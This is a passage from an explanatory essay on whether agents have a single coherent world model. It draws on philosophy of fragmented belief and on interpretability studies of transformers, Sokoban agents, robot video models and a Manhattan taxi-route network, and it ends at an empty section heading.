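# Fragmented world models and the assumption that an agent has a single coherent one

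## What a world model is, and what it means to have only one

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how the world will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and try out alternatives on it before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Most mathematical theories of rational agents assume that each agent has exactly one such model, which contains no contradictions and bears on every choice the agent makes. People often fall short of this, and a good deal of recent evidence suggests that trained neural networks do too. Their knowledge can be accurate only in some areas, change with the context, or contradict itself. Much of the theory about the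 goals of advanced AI systems assumes a single model, and it is unclear how much of that theory applies to agents that lack one.

The standard human example comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the directions of the street and the railway would differ by at least 50 degrees, so no map of the town can make all three true.

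Lewis still got around well enough. Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes the behaviour that would go with such beliefs. Standing on Nassau Street and asked for north, Lewis points across the street. Sitting on the train, he points along the tracks. To get between the street and the railway, he sets off at right angles to whichever he is on, which works. In Lewis's account, the contradiction never surfaced because his beliefs were in overlapping fragments that came into action in different situations. One fragment included the belief that the street ran east–west, another included the belief that the railway ran north–south, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. When he finally put the fragments together, he at once came to believe that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

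### One credence function and one utility function

Decision theorists have a precise description of the agent that Lewis was not. A *credence function* assigns probabilities to propositions and represents how strongly an agent believes each. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes and represents how much the agent wants each. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* combines the two in the case of someone who finds a mushroom, is 80 per cent confident that it is a tasty paddy straw, and otherwise takes it for a lethal death cap. Eating a paddy straw has utility +1, death has −100, and going hungry has −1. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in the states that would produce them:

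$$EU(A) = \sum_i Cr(S_i) \cdot U(O_i)$$

Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, while not eating it has an expected utility of −1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore doesn't eat the mushroom, even though it is probably a good one.

For an agent that acts over time, the *transition function* of its environment, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$, given the current state $s_t$ and the action taken $a_t$. A *policy*, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, is the rule that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far, $h_t$, and its task $g$, if it has one, to an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses this notation for both. A model of the transition function is a world model in the fullest sense. An agent can have a policy without such a model. A thermostat,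 for example, has a policy but does not predict the temperature of the room.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some non-trivial way, not that it make predictions about actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose controller reduces a camera's view of a living room to a position on a floor plan. The plan leaves out nearly everything about the room, but this isn't a defect. Zhu likewise points out that a model has to capture only what serves its purpose. A model can therefore be simplified without being fragmented. The robot still has a single model if one floor plan, however crude, guides everything it does.

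Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, mostly works with one credence function paired with one utility function. *Ideal agent*, by the research group Dovetail, divides an agent into a representation of values, a world model and a planning process, and calls the utility maximiser the most common ideal. The most fully worked-out related model is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI spreads its credence over every computable environment, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It shows that an agent can be uncertain without being fragmented, because it considers infinitely many hypotheses about which environment it is in but uses the same weighted collection of them to choose every action.

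This picture is convenient because two mathematical objects, one for the agent's beliefs and one for its desires, determine how it ranks its options in any situation. A theorist can vary one while holding the other fixed, for example to work out what an agent with the same beliefs would do if it wanted something else. The theorist can also ignore how the agent learns. According to Dovetail's entry *World model*, many of the results the field wants will probably follow from assuming that the agent has a reasonable world model, however it acquired one. Representation theorems, which prove that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, appear to give the picture a deeper justification.

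Researchers know that real agents cannot reach this ideal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game, and every other game it might be, in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. The guarantees that make AIXI attractive apply to agents like Alexei, not to agents like Emmy. But being smaller than the world does not by itself make an agent's model fragmented, because a small agent could in principle use one rough, consistent model for everything. Whether trained agents do so is an empirical question.

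### Beliefs that are "always on"

Egan states most clearly what a single model commits a theorist to. In a unified model, one object, such as a credence function, explains all the behaviour that a subject's beliefs produce. The beliefs are therefore "always on", meaning that any information that helps to produce one action is available for every other. His simplest counterexample is Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. When asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know, but when asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions require the same information. A high credence in "Gretl" would explain only her second answer, and a low credence would explain only her first.

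Egan argues that allowing a single model to be inconsistent would give the wrong account of Lewis's behaviour. A man who thought Princeton geometrically impossible would have given up or chosen directions at random, but Lewis acted sensibly, using one consistent map in some places and another elsewhere. Egan therefore replaces the single map with an atlas, a metaphor he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. Each page is an ordinary consistent model, and the full description of the agent also specifies which page guides which behaviour. Without that specification, the description would fit equally well a second Lewis who used the street map on the train and the railway map on the street.

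Location alone does not always determine which set of beliefs guides an agent's behavior. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker in which a student plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about the game. One set of beliefs guides his play while another guides his advice, in the same room and at the same time. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed a decision theory for agents whose beliefs are fragmented in this way.

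Egan acknowledges that a fragmented model can be made to fit any behaviour if a theorist may add a new fragment for every new circumstance. The explanation then only lists what the agent did. Appealing to fragments is informative only when a few of them account for a lot of behaviour, or when there is independent evidence of how the agent stores its information.

### Four ways to fall short

The word "fragmented" covers several conditions that have little to do with one another, and an ordinary house is enough to tell them apart.

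A *factored* model tracks each part of the world separately and ignores some or all of the dependence between parts. Suppose an oven and a hob share a fuse that blows on one day in a hundred, and nothing else ever stops them working. A householder with a factored model gives each appliance a 1 per cent chance of failing and multiplies, expecting both to be out on one day in ten thousand, when the true figure is one in a hundred. The householder's probabilities are still consistent with one another, and they would be exactly right if the appliances were on separate circuits and failed independently. This is the mildest failure of unity, because the agent has several small models and lacks only the dependence between them.

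A *partial* model is accurate for some situations and actions but gives wrong predictions, or none, for others. A householder might know what every light switch does but have no idea what the switches in the fuse box do. The householder's beliefs need not contradict each other, and nobody will notice the gap as long as nobody touches the fuse box.

In a *compartmentalised* model, one agent has several world models, each guiding behaviour under different conditions. Egan tells a true story about a friend who was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut the power to the house. The television went dark, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend then slapped their forehead, which suggests they already knew that a power cut would disable the computer too. They hadn't used that knowledge when deciding what to do next.

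An *inconsistent* model is a set of beliefs that no single probability distribution can satisfy. For example, a householder's model is inconsistent if they are certain that there is only one spare fuse, but 70 per cent sure that it is in the kitchen drawer and 60 per cent sure that it is in the garage.

Real cases can combine these conditions. Lewis had a compartmentalised model made of two maps, each consistent on its own, and his beliefs as a whole were inconsistent. But evidence for one condition is not evidence for another. A network that tracks two parts of its world separately may have no contradictory beliefs, and a theorem that requires only consistent credences would still apply to it. For a theorem about agents that succeed at every task, a partial model is a bigger problem than an accurate factored one.

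### Looking inside a network

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In each layer, one component, called attention, moves information between positions in the sequence, and another transforms the information at each position. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token.

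The *residual stream* is the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it central to how researchers analyse transformers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so early layers can pass information to later ones. If a transformer tracks the state of some world, the residual stream is a natural place to look for its representation of that state.

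Researchers look for a world model with a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity off the network's internal activity. For example, they might record the residual stream on thousands of inputs, note the true state of the world for each, and fit a linear formula that predicts the state from the recorded activity. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), linear probes on a small transformer recovered the correct probabilities for two interacting hidden processes with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. But even a close fit can mislead, because the probe may be finding information that was already in the input. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. They therefore count a world model as learned only if an equally simple probe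 on the raw input fails.

*Superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, complicates the search. A feature is roughly a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to some concept. Five features can share two dimensions if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Reading one feature then also picks up about 31 per cent of the signal from either neighbour, which does little harm so long as neighbours are seldom active together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats superposition as a leading hypothesis and notes that it may be only a useful way of thinking. Superposition concerns how a network stores information, and even a perfectly unified world model could be stored that way.

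A probe shows that information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers make a *causal intervention*, changing the internal activity and watching the output. In ablation, they delete a component's contribution. In activation patching, they copy activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If altering the supposed "position of the robot" changes the robot's next move to suit the new position, the case for a working model is much stronger. Even then, the result holds only for the inputs tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning from the interpretability researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution in a particular setup but does not fully explain the network's algorithm.

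### What experiments and proofs can establish

Small networks trained on artificial data are the only evidence that comes with a known right answer. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from processes they had designed. They could therefore calculate how a complete model and a factored model of the data would each look inside the network before checking which one it had learned. Experiments like this can show that ordinary training produces a fragmented model, and under what conditions. But the main networks in that study had four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers. They reveal tendencies of the training method, and they don't show how far those tendencies carry over to large language models.

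The evidence about deployed models is mostly behavioural. Researchers can ask for the same probability in two contexts, or check whether a model's stated beliefs match its later choices. These tests apply directly to the systems people use, but different internal structures could produce the same behaviour. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. Similarly, a language model that gives two different answers may have two compartments, or one uncertain world model and some randomness in how it picks its words.

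Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field's method as formulating and proving theorems about agents in general, and sees no role for experiments in that work. A commenter on the essay objects that such theories can be tested on humans and current AI systems, and that the field should want to know how well either fits the description of an agent. The objection seems right about the assumption that an agent has a single world model. If a theorem assumes a single credence function, no further mathematics will settle whether a given network has one. If the network has several, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to it.

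## Networks that represent the world part by part

Factoring has the clearest evidence of the four ways a model can fall short of unity. Small transformers trained on a single stream that mixes several sources learn to track each source separately, even though nothing in the stream marks the sources as separate. Other systems divide the world by object or location, but in most of them the designers chose at least part of the division, so it is harder to tell what training contributed.

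### Belief states

The transformer experiments start from a *hidden Markov model*, a simple random machine with a few hidden states. At each step, the machine changes state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities, and prints a symbol. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot be sure which state the machine is in, but can assign a probability to each one. These probabilities make up the observer's *belief state*. With three hidden states, the three probabilities must add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that the machine is in a particular state.

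Each new symbol moves the point. Write the current probabilities as a row $\eta$, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while printing $x$. The ideal update is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator adds up the entries above it, so that the new probabilities again sum to 1. For some machines, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle.

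Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on the output of one such machine, called Mess3. They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional residual stream to the ideal belief states, and the mapped points formed the fractal. As a control, they shuffled which belief state went with which input and refitted the map. The points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

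Another experiment used a machine that prints two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. Several belief states can imply the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Although training scored the network on one bit at a time, it also stored the information it needed to predict later bits.

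### Multiplying dimensions or adding them

A world with several parts allows two kinds of representation. Suppose that five machines with three hidden states each run side by side. Together they have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of states. A *joint* representation keeps a probability for every combination, which takes 242 numbers. A factored representation keeps a separate triangle for each machine, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. For machines with $d_1, \ldots, d_N$ states, the two counts are

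$$D_{\text{joint}} = \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{\text{factored}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

The gap grows quickly. With twenty such machines, the joint representation needs about 3.5 billion numbers and the factored one needs 40.

The cheaper representation sometimes costs nothing in accuracy. Shai and colleagues proved that factoring is lossless when the parts are *conditionally independent*, meaning that they evolve separately once the observer has taken the latest token into account. The reason is visible with two machines. If the observer's belief is currently a product, $\eta_1(a)\,\eta_2(b)$, and the effect of a token $x$ on the pair is also a product, then the updated belief is proportional to

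$$\sum_{a,b} \eta_1(a)\,\eta_2(b)\,T_1^{(x)}(a \to a')\,T_2^{(x)}(b \to b') = \left[\sum_a \eta_1(a)\,T_1^{(x)}(a \to a')\right]\left[\sum_b \eta_2(b)\,T_2^{(x)}(b \to b')\right]$$

The sum splits into one factor for each machine, so a belief that starts as a product remains a product after every token. An observer can update the two triangles separately without losing any information.

This can work even when one part influences another. The second machine's moves might depend on the symbol the first has just printed. An observer who saw that symbol knows what the influence was and can still update each triangle separately.

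### What factoring costs when the parts are not independent

Consider two switches, each of which is on half the time, that agree on 80 per cent of occasions. The true probabilities are 0.4 for both on, 0.4 for both off, and 0.1 for each of the two ways of disagreeing. A factored model knows only that each switch is on half the time. It multiplies, and gives all four cases a probability of 0.25. The usual measure of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities:

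$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits per observation}$$

Recording a pair of switch positions takes an average of 1.72 bits with the true model and 2 bits with the factored model.

The factored model is still a single consistent probability distribution. Its four probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, as in any product of distributions, since (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. It gives the correct probabilities for each switch alone but the wrong ones for the two together. The householder's beliefs about the spare fuse, by contrast, fit no joint distribution. A theorem that requires accurate credences, and not only consistent ones, applies to the factored model only to the extent that the ignored dependence is small.

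### Five processes in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues tested which representation ordinary training produces. They ran five processes in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, each printing one of three symbols at every step. The other two, called Bloch walks, were of a more general kind whose state is also a list of three numbers, and each printed one of four symbols. The researchers merged the five symbols from each step into a single token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens, and trained a transformer to predict the next one. The network received each token only as an identifying number, with no indication that it stood for five symbols.

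The joint theory predicts that the network's activity will span 242 dimensions, and the factored theory predicts 10. Activity rarely spreads evenly over all its available dimensions, so the researchers counted how many were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance. By that measure, the ideal joint beliefs take up 135 dimensions and the ideal factored beliefs take up 10. The network's activity took up about 100 before training and 11 afterwards.

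The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so this result could reflect a shortage of space. But Shai and colleagues also trained networks with up to 480 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, and got similar results.

To see whether each process had its own part of the residual stream, the researchers varied each process's symbols in turn, held the other four processes' symbols fixed, and recorded the directions in which activity changed. The five sets of directions took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they hardly overlapped. The division was already present in the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. The embedding also had about 12 dimensions, the number needed to represent the five alphabets separately: two for each three-symbol alphabet and three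 for each four-symbol one.

Such a network does not have a compartmentalised model. The probability of the next token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so the network needs all five belief states to predict any token well. In Egan's terms, the beliefs are still "always on".

### When the parts depend on one another

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the symbols produced by those before it. This made the processes correlated but still conditionally independent, and the network again learned a factored representation. Factoring was still the ideal solution here, as well as the more compact one.

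In the harder test, the researchers broke conditional independence by swapping the true token for a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. A real token carries evidence about all five processes, while a random one carries none, and an observer cannot tell which tokens are real. The observer's beliefs about the processes therefore become linked, because they all depend on whether the same token was real. A factored representation cannot represent those links, so it makes worse predictions.

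The networks still learned factored representations at first. At every noise level, their activity collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there for the rest of training when noise was rare, but when noise was more common, it later spread gradually into more dimensions, and the networks recovered some of the information they had been missing.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an *inductive bias* towards factoring, meaning that the architecture and training method favour it over other solutions that fit the data as well or better. They call the general claim the *factored world hypothesis*. The experiment supports some kind of bias, but training may simply pick up first whatever reduces prediction error most. Each process's own state is more informative than the links between processes, so a network could learn the states first without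 favouring parts as such. Both explanations fit this experiment, and separating them would take data in which the links between parts matter more for prediction than the parts themselves.

Like transformers, recurrent networks matched the factored prediction more closely than the joint one. Recurrent networks are an older type that processes a sequence one step at a time. The match was good in small recurrent networks and less clear in larger ones.

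### Agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in feedback* extends the theory to sources that influence each other in a loop. Each "agent" is a random machine with a memory. It receives a symbol, updates its memory and sends out a symbol, which becomes another agent's input. The paper proves that two such machines in a loop can reproduce any process that generates a pair of symbols at each step. Since a description in terms of interacting parts always exists for such a process, finding one shows little, and it is useful only if the parts are small.

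The researchers tested this with a version of the telephone game in which up to five agents form a ring and each passes its output to the next. Tracking one agent takes eight numbers, because its memory state and latest action have nine possible combinations. Five agents therefore need 40 numbers in factored form and 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 in joint form. With three or more agents, the trained transformer's activity matched the factored prediction to within one dimension at the 95 per cent mark. With five agents, the ideal joint beliefs would have needed 124 dimensions at that mark, about eleven times as many as the factored ones.

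The factored beliefs also controlled the network's predictions. In a two-agent network, the researchers replaced the part of the residual stream that represented one agent with the belief that a different history would have justified, and left the other agent's part unchanged. The predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones for the new combination of beliefs. The intervention didn't work for every process they tried.

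Missing information undoes the factoring. When the researchers removed one agent's actions from the training data, the observer had to consider every message that the agent might have sent. Each possible message is evidence about the sender's memory and also changes the receiver's, so beliefs about the two agents become linked. In the processes they used, the ideal beliefs grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The transformers' activity grew from 16 dimensions to 27 on average, and it increased in all ten comparisons.

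The condition that lets a network factor its beliefs without losing accuracy will often fail for language models, because text leaves out most of what happens in the world it describes. Shai and colleagues expect large models to factor anyway, because no residual stream could hold joint beliefs about everything in their training data. That is a good argument that large models must simplify somehow, but it doesn't establish that they do so by dividing the world into its real parts. *Beliefs in feedback* notes that one process can have several factorisations, and that nobody yet knows which a transformer tends to find. Counting dimensions would also miss beliefs that a large model stores in superposition.

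### Divisions that designers make

Object-centric world models get their parts in a different way. In a typical design, one network converts an image into a fixed number of vectors, or *slots*, with one slot intended for each object. A second network predicts how each slot will change:

$$s_k' = f\left(s_k,\, a,\, \sum_{j \neq k} g(s_k, s_j)\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is the slot for object $k$, $a$ is the action taken, $f$ describes how an object moves, and $g$ describes how object $j$ affects object $k$. Without $g$, the model's dynamics would be fully factored, and it would predict that two billiard balls pass straight through each other. Including $g$ allows the model to predict a collision while still storing the balls separately. The designers choose the number of slots and the form of the equation, and training determines which parts of the image go into which slot and what $f$ and $g$ compute.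 A related design, recurrent independent mechanisms, gives each module its own rule for changing over time and lets the modules exchange information only sparingly.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, divide the world into laws instead. Their world model is a collection of hundreds of short computer programs, which a language model writes after seeing less than a minute of play in a video game. Each program covers one regularity. For example, one might specify that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. A program that has no bearing on some quantity treats all of its values as equally likely. The model multiplies the programs' predictions together:

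$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

where $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions, and the weight $\theta_i$ for how much program $i$ counts. The system fits the weights to the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights fall too low.

Suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall. One program gives a 90 per cent chance of moving and a 10 per cent chance of staying put. Another, which deals with walls, gives 5 and 95 per cent. If both have a weight of 1, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.045 for moving and 0.095 for staying put, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a 32 per cent chance of moving. If the wall program has a weight of 2, the chance drops to about 2 per cent. The model combines the conflicting programs before making any prediction, so a single distribution guides behaviour. A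 collection of conflicting parts can therefore still work as one model, provided that something reconciles them every time.

*PoE-World* also factors in the ordinary sense, treating every feature of every object, such as a ball's vertical velocity, as independent of the others given the history so far. On random frames from the game Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted 76 per cent of the moving objects' features correctly, but it got the entire next observation right only 31 per cent of the time. To rule out impossible scenes, Piriyakulkij and colleagues added hard constraints on the whole observation, which restore some of the dependence between features that the independence assumption removes. The constraints barely changed single-step accuracy, but a planner using the model succeeded in five of nine attempts with them and two of nine without.

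The approach needed very little data. Of the methods the researchers compared, only this one collected the key in Montezuma's Revenge, and it did so again in a rearranged level it had never seen. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed to get the key even after 20 million steps, although with that much practice it was far better than PoE-World at Pong. *PoE-World* shows that a model made of parts can be useful, but it is not evidence that learning produces such parts unaided. The researchers supplied the objects with a detector they adjusted by hand for each game, and they assumed that the objects' features were independent.

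### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Agents that play Sokoban fall in between. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Several studies have examined a type of network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It learns by trial and error which moves lead to reward, and none of its components is designed to predict what the board will look like next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates these numbers several times before each move.

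Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes that could read two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used only the network's activations at that square did almost as well as probes that used a three-by-three block around it, so the information about each square was mostly stored at that square. Together, the directions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

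These arrows also helped determine what the agent did. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Depending on which layer they altered, the agent took the long route itself in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81 per cent. Random changes of the same size succeeded in at most about a third of trials.

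The agent builds its plan from many places at once, extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. The agent failed every level when it had to move immediately, but solved the great majority when it had to wait a few steps first, which gave the network time for more computation. In similar levels, longer corridors required longer waits. The agent could see the whole board from the start, but a route that began at the far end of the corridor had to grow back to the entrance before it could affect the first push. Until more computation extended the route that far, the agent's plans for different parts of the board conflicted.

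Sometimes the parts never became consistent with each other. When Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route by removing a wall during play, the agent switched to it in some levels and ignored it in others. They suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops revising them. They also suspect that it uses different mechanisms to plan its own movements and those of the boxes, because their interventions on the two kinds of plan failed in different ways.

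### Squares, not boxes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the channels of another DRC in more detail. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers taken across every square of the board. They found that many channels represent a single direction of movement. A high value in a "push right" channel at some square means any box on that square will go right. No channel represents a particular box, and a box's identity is only implicit in the chain of squares leading away from it.

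This scheme has a problem when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, since one square can't hold both arrows for the same moment. The network solves this by storing the second box's direction in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moving it to a short-term channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they wiped those channels' memory from one step to the next, the proportion of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they wiped the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference.

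The researchers then examined the weights that connect each square to its neighbours. In the "push right" channels, these weights spread activity one square to the right, which is how far a push to the right moves a box. Negative activity at walls and other obstacles stops a route from growing through them, and it can also travel back along a route and erase it. The network has therefore learned part of a transition function, even though its training never rewarded it for predicting anything. Because the same local rule applies at every square, it extends to larger boards. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a forty-by-forty level when they made these weights 1.4 times as large.

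The plan channels also make belief and desire hard to separate. A high value at a square predicts where a box will go, but it also works as a score, because the agent takes whichever competing route has more activity. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to an internal value function, with some differences. For example, each move slightly reduces the agent's reward, but the activity along a route does not reflect its length. Shorter routes usually win because they link up with a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. It is hard to see how a theorist could vary the utility function while holding the credence function fixed in a network where the same numbers serve as both.

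The network learned the arrows, the rule that extends them and the competition between routes during training. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks with different random starting points. The division into squares, however, was made easy by the architecture. A DRC is a convolutional network, so its internal activity is laid out like the board and the same weights apply at every square. Bush and colleagues expected to find plans stored square by square for this reason. These agents therefore don't show that a network without this built-in layout would divide the world by location rather than by object.

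### Video models and the objects that robots handle

Robotics researchers use large video models as simulators. Such a model receives an opening image and the exact sequence of commands for a robot, and generates a video of what will happen. It has no built-in representations of arms or objects. Its videos can look convincing and still be wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models against recordings of real robots and human hands carrying out the same actions. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water, and opening and closing drawers. About 40 per cent of the attempts failed in the recordings where people steered a robot or used their own hands, so a good model had to predict failures as well as successes.

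One measure, spatial alignment, scores from 0 to 100 how closely things in the generated video follow their real positions. The researchers calculated it separately for the arm and for the object it was handling. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2 robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm and 45.4 on the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored lower on the object on every type of robot, and also when human hands did the handling.

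Much of the gap comes from the task itself. The commands largely specify where the arm will go, so a model can place it well by following them. Where the fruit goes depends on friction, grip and whether the fingers closed in the right place, which the model has to infer. In one example from Duan and colleagues, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. In another, the arm's movements score 80.8 for alignment, but the drawer stays open in the video even though the real robot closed it.

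These errors fit the definition of a partial model. They could also come from a factored model, if the network predicted the arm and the fruit separately and largely ignored the link between them. The scores can't show which kind of model produced the errors, because the evaluators themselves separated the arm from the object by outlining each in the recordings. Unlike the transformer studies, this study did not examine the models' internal activity.

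The same weakness appears under a different scoring method. *WorldPhy* (2026) is a benchmark that rates generated robot videos for physical plausibility instead of comparing them with what a real robot did. The 13 world models it covered also had trouble with how robots and objects interact and how objects move.

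## A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Researchers have studied a network that predicts the next turn of a taxi ride through Manhattan. One group tested the routes it generates and concluded that its map of the city was incoherent. Another group later examined the same network's internal activity and found an accurate map.

### Predicting the next turn

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination, a string of compass directions and an end marker. They trained networks on these rides without giving them a map or coordinates.

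The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of three sets of rides. In the first (2.9 million rides), taxis took the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real rides. For the second (31 million), the researchers added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic before working out the shortest routes. In the third (91 million), taxis wandered at random.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn more than 99 per cent of the time, and a linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of trips that were not in its training data.

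Vafa and colleagues proved that if a network allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible route, it also allows exactly the legal routes. But a network can be nearly right about next moves without having anything close to the right map. In their example, a version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

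### Two routes to the same corner

They therefore designed tests that check moves further ahead. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both arrive at the same corner with the same destination. From then on, the same moves are legal for both. The *compression* test generates 30 continuations after the first route and checks whether the network also allows them after the second. The network allows a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. The pair fails if, for example, the network continues the first route with "east, south, south" but gives the final "south" almost no probability when the same moves follow the second route.

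The *distinction* test uses routes that end at different corners. Suppose a taxi can go two blocks east and then north from one corner, but not from the other, because no street goes north at that point. A network with the right map allows "east, east, north" only after the route to the first corner. The test measures how many of the real differences the network reproduces (recall) and how many of the differences in its predictions are real (precision).

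The random-walk network scored 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall on the distinction test, but only 0.50 on the compression test. The other two networks did badly on both tests, with compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05. The results depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers lowered it from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.79 and its recall was still 0.97. At 0.0001 per cent, its compression score reached 0.99, but its recall fell to 0.11 because the lower threshold allowed too much.

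The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They generated rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and gave them to an algorithm that used real streets wherever it could, adding a false one only when a ride didn't fit. The resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they randomly relabelled moves in valid rides to match the network's error rate. The map from those rides looked much more like Manhattan.

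Finally, they forced the taxis to make detours by replacing some of the network's moves with other legal ones. When they replaced 75 per cent of moves at random, the random-walk network still produced a valid ride 74 per cent of the time. This fell to 51 per cent when they always substituted the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The network trained on shortest routes was far more fragile. Replacing 1 per cent of its moves at random cut its success rate from 99 to 69 per cent. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and some of them later reached a similar conclusion about a network trained on planetary orbits.

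### The map inside

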